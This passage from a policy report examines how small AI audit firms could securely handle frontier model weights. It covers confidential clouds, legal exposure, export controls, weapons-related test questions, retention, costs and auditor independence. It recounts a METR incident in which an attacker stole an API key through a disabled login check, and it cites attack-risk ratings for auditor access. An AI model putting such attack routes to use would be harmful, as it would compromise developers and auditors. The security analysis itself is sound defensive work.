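| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, opened in January 2026 | AWS, with European staff | Owner | Separate buildings, systems and operations |
| S3NS | Thales, a French defence company | Google supplies the technology and has an observer's seat with no vote or veto | Thales controls the operation |
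| Bleu | A French company created by Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft supplies the technology and owns no shares | No physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud |

The AWS service protects mainly against interruption and remote access from outside Europe. AWS says the service would continue to operate if Europe were cut off. But Amazon owns the service, so an American court could conclude that Amazon controls the data. That conclusion would be harder to reach for S3NS or Bleu, where the American company is only a supplier.

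France certifies clouds for sensitive data under its SecNumCloud scheme. S3NS received this qualification in December 2025, after five years of work, for its infrastructure, platform and container services. Geraud de Lescazes said Google itself could not qualify because it is an American company with American capital. He also said the European Commission had chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for some of its sensitive work. All these descriptions come from companies that sell or supply the services.

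The European Commission published a broader measure, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases. It rates a service on eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law, control over data and keys, day-to-day operation and the supply chain. Each objective gets a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full digital sovereignty). For an auditor worried about American court orders, the level for legal exposure is more useful than the overall score, since a service could do well on energy use or security and still belong to an American parent company.

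None of these three clouds seems to publicly list a confidential GPU. The European confidential H100s found in the previous section are in the ordinary Dutch regions of Azure and Google. An auditor may therefore have to choose between an American-owned cloud whose operator can't read the data and a European-controlled one whose operator can. If the audit needs a large model, the European company's administrators would have access to unencrypted weights in GPU memory, and the developer would have to trust them as it would trust an auditor's staff.

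An auditor considering a sovereign cloud should ask which GPU it would get, whether the GPU's enclave mode is on, and who checks the attestation. A cloud with no connection to Google's or Microsoft's network can't use their services for checking attestation, so someone has to run an independent one. An independent service would also remove one of the weaknesses of the Gemini trial.

### Does an auditor's own facility give full control?

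On-premise computing gives the auditor more control of its data by removing the cloud company, along with its administrators and foreign parent. Section 2713 covers providers of communication and computing services, so it probably wouldn't apply to a private server that an auditor uses only for its own work.

A court can send an order for audit data directly to the auditor. If someone sued the developer over harm caused by its model and learned that an auditor had tested the model for that same danger, their lawyers would want the test transcripts. A Belgian court could order the auditor to produce them, and an American court might try to do the same if the auditor had an office in the United States. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would not override a valid order, though the auditor could ask the judge to limit who may read the transcripts.

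An auditor that keeps the data on its own machines would receive any order for it directly and could object before handing anything over, whereas a cloud company might have to obey a warrant without telling its customer. But Microsoft has a large legal department and says it fights every request, while a firm of ten people would have to find and pay a lawyer within days. The auditor also loses the protection of Article 32 of the Data Act, which covers foreign orders to providers of data processing services and would not cover an order for data on the auditor's own machines.

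The developer gives up more than the auditor does, because once it has sent readable weights to the auditor's building, a court can get them from the auditor, perhaps before the developer can object. The contract should require the auditor to tell the developer about any order at once, unless the law forbids it. The developer can protect itself better by keeping the decryption key and letting the weights run only in an enclave on the auditor's server, so that the auditor has no readable weights to surrender.

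### When weights cross a border

Sending model weights abroad can count as an export, whether on a drive or over a network. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Governments can bring such controls back quickly, and even without them, sanctions or other restrictions may apply to a particular recipient. A developer should check the rules shortly before it sends the weights, and the auditor should not book a machine abroad until the developer has done so.

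American export rules affect clouds as well as guarded rooms. A confidential computing machine in the Netherlands is abroad, even if an American company owns it. The rules do not treat sending or storing data as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and meets certain conditions, including limits on the countries where it is stored. This exception could cover encrypted weights stored on a Dutch disk. It is less clear whether it still applies once an enclave there decrypts the weights to run the model, so a developer with controlled weights would need legal advice.

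Working on the developer's premises avoids moving the weights, but export controls may still apply. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If the weights were controlled, a Belgian auditor in a Californian office might need a licence to examine them. The auditor could avoid needing a licence by using an interface that shows only the model's answers, if those answers contain no controlled information.

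### Questions about biological and nuclear weapons

Test questions about nuclear weapons can be secret even if no government wrote them. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials can be "Restricted Data" from the moment it is created. An auditor who wrote a very good question about a weapon's design could therefore produce secret information without seeing a classified document. Using a commercial enclave would not make it lawful to store such a question, because the law requires approved facilities and people with clearance. Government specialists would normally have to write and run these tests, and a private auditor could receive a summary.

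Biology has no close equivalent of this rule, but export controls in the United States and the EU cover some technical information about making dangerous pathogens. These controls generally exempt information that is already public. An auditor's unpublished questions may not qualify, even if each fact in them comes from a scientific journal, because the combination could be new. Publishing the questions would avoid the licence problem but would ruin the test and could help an attacker.

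The transcripts can be more sensitive than the questions. A harmless-looking question might lead a model without safeguards to give a working method, and neither party can know this before the test. An auditor of nuclear or biological risks should agree in advance on who reviews such answers, where they are stored and which official to call if one appears to contain secret information. The program in the enclave could also release only the score of any answer above a set danger level, and withhold the text until the reviewer has read it.

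### Patient records

Under the GDPR, the hospital is usually responsible for deciding why and how to use patient records. The law still applies when codes replace names, because the records remain personal data as long as someone can link them back to patients. If an American supplier reads individual records or transcripts from a European test, even just on a screen, that counts as a transfer. The hospital can avoid this by sending the supplier only combined results that identify nobody.

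An enclave on the hospital's own server would keep the records where they are and stop staff from copying the supplier's model. If the hospital rents a confidential cloud machine instead, it should hold the encryption key to the records itself and choose a region its privacy officer has approved.

A hosting decision can be hard to reverse. France chose Microsoft to host its national health-data platform, and a parliamentary inquiry has since called the project a failure on every count. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, France has only recently begun to move away. An audit is much smaller and ends after a few weeks, so a hospital could choose a different host for the next one if the test software works on both.

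### Who should own the findings

Nobody can own the fact that a model is dangerous, so a contract should settle separately who holds the copyright in the report, who may publish it, who may show it to a regulator and who keeps the evidence. At present each developer negotiates its own terms, and outsiders rarely see them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of audits that use non-public information.

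The auditor should own its report and its questions, and the developer should keep its weights and the technical details it disclosed. The developer needs time to correct errors and repair weaknesses, but it should have no say over the text beyond the narrow right, described earlier, to remove secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The contract should give the auditor an express right to show the full report to a regulator. Otherwise, an auditor that found a serious danger might have to break its confidentiality agreement to warn anyone.

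Transcripts mix the auditor's questions with the model's answers, so neither side obviously owns them. The auditor should keep them so it can defend its findings, and should let the developer see the passages behind a disputed conclusion. If those passages would reveal reusable questions to the developer, a neutral expert could read them instead.

### How long to keep transcripts

An auditor that keeps everything has more data that thieves could steal or courts could demand, but if it destroys transcripts too soon, it can't answer a developer who disputes the results. There is no agreed retention period for AI audits, but the following schedule would balance these risks.

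| Audit data | When to destroy it |
|---|---|
| Weights and their keys | As soon as testing ends and both sides confirm that no test needs repeating |
| Dangerous answers | After the experts have scored them, unless a regulator needs them as evidence |
| Patient records and transcripts that contain them | When the hospital's stated purpose ends |
| Other full transcripts | 90 days after the final report |
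| Transcripts that support a finding | When nobody relies on the finding any longer, with a review each year |
| Hashes, attestations and access logs | After several years, because they contain no questions or weights |

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse when those conditions change, for example when the developer updates the model. Auditors could also review the evidence when a finding lapses. They could keep the transcripts behind it for as long as the audited version is in use, and for a short period afterwards in case of a dispute.

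The deletion schedule must stop if a court order arrives or a lawsuit becomes likely, because destroying evidence at that point can be a crime. The auditor should therefore set the deletion dates before the audit and follow them every time. In a cloud, it also has to find any copies in backups and logs, or encrypt the transcripts with a key used only for them and destroy the key. On its own premises, it can shred the drives, but this won't delete transcripts that anyone has taken home on a laptop.

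## What does each option ask of a small audit firm?

Most organisations that audit advanced AI models are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals, grew from eight people to about 30 during 2026.

The best-known auditors have far more money than they used to. In August, METR announced about $71 million in donor commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income has probably grown less than these figures suggest. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced that Vals AI had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation.

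A new firm with ten employees has no such reserves and has to pay for security before it earns anything. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that auditors must show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it.

### A year's work for ten people

The table gives rough estimates of how many working days the firm would spend on security and computing in the first year. They are based on the firm's ten employees each working 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total, and on four three-week audits, as in the cost comparison. There seem to be no published measurements to check the estimates against.

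| Task (estimated days in the first year) | Confidential cloud | Own secure room | Developer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-round security: laptops, access reviews, logs, training, certification | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Build and configure the enclave's software | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Rebuild the software and check attestations | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Issue, store and cancel keys and passwords | 13 | 13 | 8 |
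| Get code approved | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Manage quotas and spending | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and install the server, and prepare the room | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Install patches and deal with hardware faults | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Check alarms, locks and entry logs | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Vet staff | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Keep a second person in the room during tests | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Receive, wipe and destroy drives | 0 | 16 | 0 |
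| Travel, learn site rules and pass exit checks | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **222** | **426** | **190** |
| **Share of the firm's time** | **10%** | **19%** | **9%** |

In the cloud, much of the specialised work comes before the first audit. Someone has to build software that the developer can reproduce, write the program that checks attestations and set up the key store. A firm of biologists may have no one who can do this. About 48 days of the work don't recur, so the total falls to 174 days in the second year. The 32 days for code approval is the least certain figure, because no trial recorded how long approval takes with real secrets.

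A firm with its own room has to do nearly all the same work as one using the cloud, since developers will probably want an enclave there too. It also takes on 211 days of work that a cloud company's staff would do. If a drive fails, the firm can't let a repair engineer into the room alone, and it can't return the drive to the manufacturer if it might hold readable weights.

Patches can interrupt an audit. METR's security rules, described in its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), allow three days to install critical patches and seven for others. On an owned server, the firm must also patch the firmware, which changes the values in the attestation. If a critical patch arrives in the second week of an audit, the firm must stop the tests, install the patch and ask the developer to approve the new values.

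Working on the developer's premises takes the firm the fewest days because the developer looks after the machines. But the firm still has to protect its own laptops, notes and draft findings, so it still needs the 110 days of year-round security work.

If every task takes 50% longer than estimated, using the cloud would take 15% of the firm's time and running its own room would take 29%. The firm may also struggle to hire people who could do this work faster. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that high pay at AI companies makes recruiting harder.

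### Cover for holidays and sickness

The two-person rule creates a staffing problem that the table doesn't show. There are about 260 weekdays in a year, so someone who works 220 of them is away 15% of the time. If the firm has vetted only two people to enter its room, and their absences are unrelated, both are available on 72% of days (0.85²). With three vetted people, at least two are available on 94% of days, and with four, on 99%.

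A ten-person firm would therefore need to vet three or four employees for a room that only two use at a time. This conflicts with another good practice, telling as few people as possible about an audit. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. It also makes a secret copy of its test code for each evaluation. Codenames cost almost nothing, but a small firm can't limit knowledge of a model to a small share of its staff if four of the ten must be ready to enter the room.

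The firm also needs someone to respond to alarms. METR's systems escalate any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours. An employee could check a cloud alert from home, but an alarm in the secure room may require two people to travel there.

### Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts

With financial support from Google, RUSI consulted 39 experts on how attackers could exploit the access that developers give auditors. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates types of access, such as sending prompts or changing a model's weights, against risks such as model theft. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for an attack, which would be much harder without it.

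RUSI rates access to computing infrastructure as high risk for credential compromise, in which an attacker steals a password or key, and for access persistence, in which access continues after the audit should have ended. It rates the same access as medium risk for theft of the model. RUSI calls these ratings indicative, and they are based on expert judgement and published cases, not on a count of attacks on auditors.

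A recent incident at METR supports the concern about credentials. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the machine, asked one of the agents for its key to a developer's public models, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker also added a separate key to get back into the machine later. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

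METR took so long to notice partly because it received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. A small firm that rents its own machines would receive the bill, but its quota would limit the damage. Eight confidential H100s on Azure in East US 2 can't cost more than about $28,000 in three weeks, however heavily a thief uses them. The firm should keep its quota close to what its audits need, and check that its quotas for other machine types wouldn't let a thief start a hundred of them.

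In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a tool for viewing test transcripts. The database was meant to hold only data from less sensitive models, but some sensitive material was in it by mistake. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR found no sign that the attackers exploited it. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive information in either incident. This is METR's own account, which it showed to several AI companies before publication, though its security consultants helped investigate.

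An enclave would not have prevented either incident, because the key and the transcripts were on ordinary machines. An isolated room would have kept the transcripts from attackers on the internet, but only until someone copied them to an office computer to write the report. During the May attack, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. A firm that did the same with a week left in an audit could lose much of that week.

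METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Two such hires would make up a fifth of a ten-person firm, which would probably have to rely on consultants instead.

RUSI recommends hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, checks for dormant accounts and a mandatory security review of the auditor before the auditor gets access. It makes developers responsible for the technical measures, and makes developers and auditors jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms. A small firm would therefore have to train its staff, watch for unusual activity and report breaches, even if the developer owned all the machines.

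### Certificates and insurance

An AI audit firm can use one SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate to demonstrate its security to several developers. For SOC 2, the firm describes its system and safeguards, and an independent accountant examines them. A Type 1 report covers whether the safeguards were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

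ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A certification body reviews the firm's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

METR had about 30 staff when accountants examined its system for a SOC 2 Type 1 report. The report covers METR's safeguards on 1 August 2025, and the accountants signed it on 16 December. A firm that needs a report to win a contract should therefore start months ahead. The accountants examined only security, not SOC 2's separate categories for confidentiality and privacy.

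METR's system runs on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon guards the servers and destroys old hardware. The accountants did not examine Amazon's work, and their opinion assumes that Amazon's safeguards are effective. METR reviews Amazon's own audit reports once a year. A firm with its own room couldn't rely on a cloud company's reports, so its accountant would need to examine the locks, entry logs and shredded drives as well.

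A cloud company's certificates cover its own buildings, staff and machines. They don't show whether the auditor gave a former employee's password to someone else, left a key in a public app or forgot to check an attestation. The auditor's own report can also leave out some systems. METR's report excluded test areas and non-production accounts, so it probably didn't cover the personal machine from which the attacker stole the key.

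Fees for both kinds of certification depend on the size of the firm and the system, and reliable public prices for small AI auditors are hard to find. As an illustration, if certification, security tests and insurance cost $60,000 a year in total, they would add $15,000 to each audit at a small firm that runs four audits a year, but only $3,000 at a firm that runs 20.

The firm may need cyber insurance for the cost of a break-in, and professional liability insurance in case a client claims an audit was wrong. A ten-person firm is unlikely to find affordable cover for the full value of a leading model's weights, so its contracts should limit what a developer can claim. RUSI suggests liability waivers or legal protection for good-faith research into dangerous capabilities. The firm would also be easier to insure if the developer kept the key to the weights.

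### Who pays the auditor?

A developer can give an auditor free use of its models, free computing or money. METR relies mainly on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of leading developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge.

These gifts can be worth more than an auditor's own computing. The attacker used $600,000 in credits in three weeks, more than five times the $113,000 the small firm would pay to rent confidential machines for a year. A developer can stop giving credits at any time, and an auditor that depends on them may hesitate to offend the developer. Barnes acknowledges in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gives free model access as an example.

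Donations can replace some of these credits. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026.

Free cloud credits create a similar problem, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop models. An auditor with credits from Google has a financial reason to use Google's cloud, even when it is auditing a Google model. If the developer provides the machines, it can limit the audit by supplying too few. The auditor might then have to test a model only on short tasks because it lacks the GPU time for long ones.

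There are some good arguments for having developers pay for audits. Developers create the risks and have the money to examine them, and most companies already pay their own financial auditors. Donations are unpredictable and may not grow with the number of models. According to CNBC, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to embed auditors at Anthropic. Anthropic says it does this because the work is important and urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

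The main objection is that an auditor may soften its findings to keep a client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Auditors may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

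A small firm is especially vulnerable to losing a client. If it does two audits a year for each of two developers and one of them leaves, it loses half its income and might have to dismiss five people. It could protect itself by agreeing a fixed fee in advance, collecting it before it reports, and publishing how much of its income comes from each developer. But the developer could still choose a more lenient auditor next time, so who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays.

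### Making the work easier to afford

Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent fund that would select and pay the auditors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The fund would set minimum security standards for auditors and rotate those that work with only one developer.

Koivula and Tlaie compare the AI fund to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems. Developers could still influence the fund, because the Frontier Model Forum would help start it.

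A fund could also pay for a secure facility that several auditors share. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* similarly proposes secure reading rooms where auditors could work with model weights. The host would do most of the 211 extra days of work that the small firm would need for a room of its own.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test AI companies against safety criteria. CNBC reports that California has recently passed two laws, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress would also use independent verification organisations. Licensing could make it harder for a developer to choose an auditor with low standards, but each new requirement would take up more of a small firm's time.

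Standard contracts would help because developers still decide on access case by case, as RUSI found. If they all accepted the same security review, the firm could complete it once instead of repeating it for each developer. A contract could also set the date when every password and key expires. If standard terms and test programs halved the time spent on code approval, the firm would save 16 days a year.

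Ready-made enclave software could save more. Building the software and checking attestations takes an estimated 60 days in the first year, so halving that work would save 30 days. An independent expert could check the software once for many auditors, though any fault the expert missed would affect all of them. Auditors already share other tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the free release of Hawk, its cloud platform for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses. An auditor that wants to keep its tests secret would still need to set up an enclave.

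A small firm that works inside the developer avoids the cost of the machines, and no new institution is needed. But this arrangement would make the firm more dependent on the developer if the developer also paid its fees.

### Will large consultancies take over?

Large firms can handle a high fixed workload more easily. Year-round security takes about 5% of the ten-person firm's time. A firm with 1,000 employees would have more to protect, but even ten times as much security work would take only 0.5% of its time. It could also wait months for a developer to approve its staff, and losing one audit client would hardly affect it. However, a large consultancy may have a conflict of interest because it sells other services to the developer it audits, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

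Small specialist firms have skills that consultancies can't easily replace. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with the ability to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI chose four specialist organisations for its recent assessments.

Small firms are therefore more likely to lose the audits that involve model weights than to disappear. They could continue to test models through ordinary interfaces, while firms that can afford guards and insurance take the audits that involve weights. A small firm could keep doing those audits if a large firm or public body ran the secure machines while the small firm wrote the tests, judged the answers and signed its own findings. The contract would have to let the small firm keep its questions secret from its partner and publish its findings even if the partner objects.
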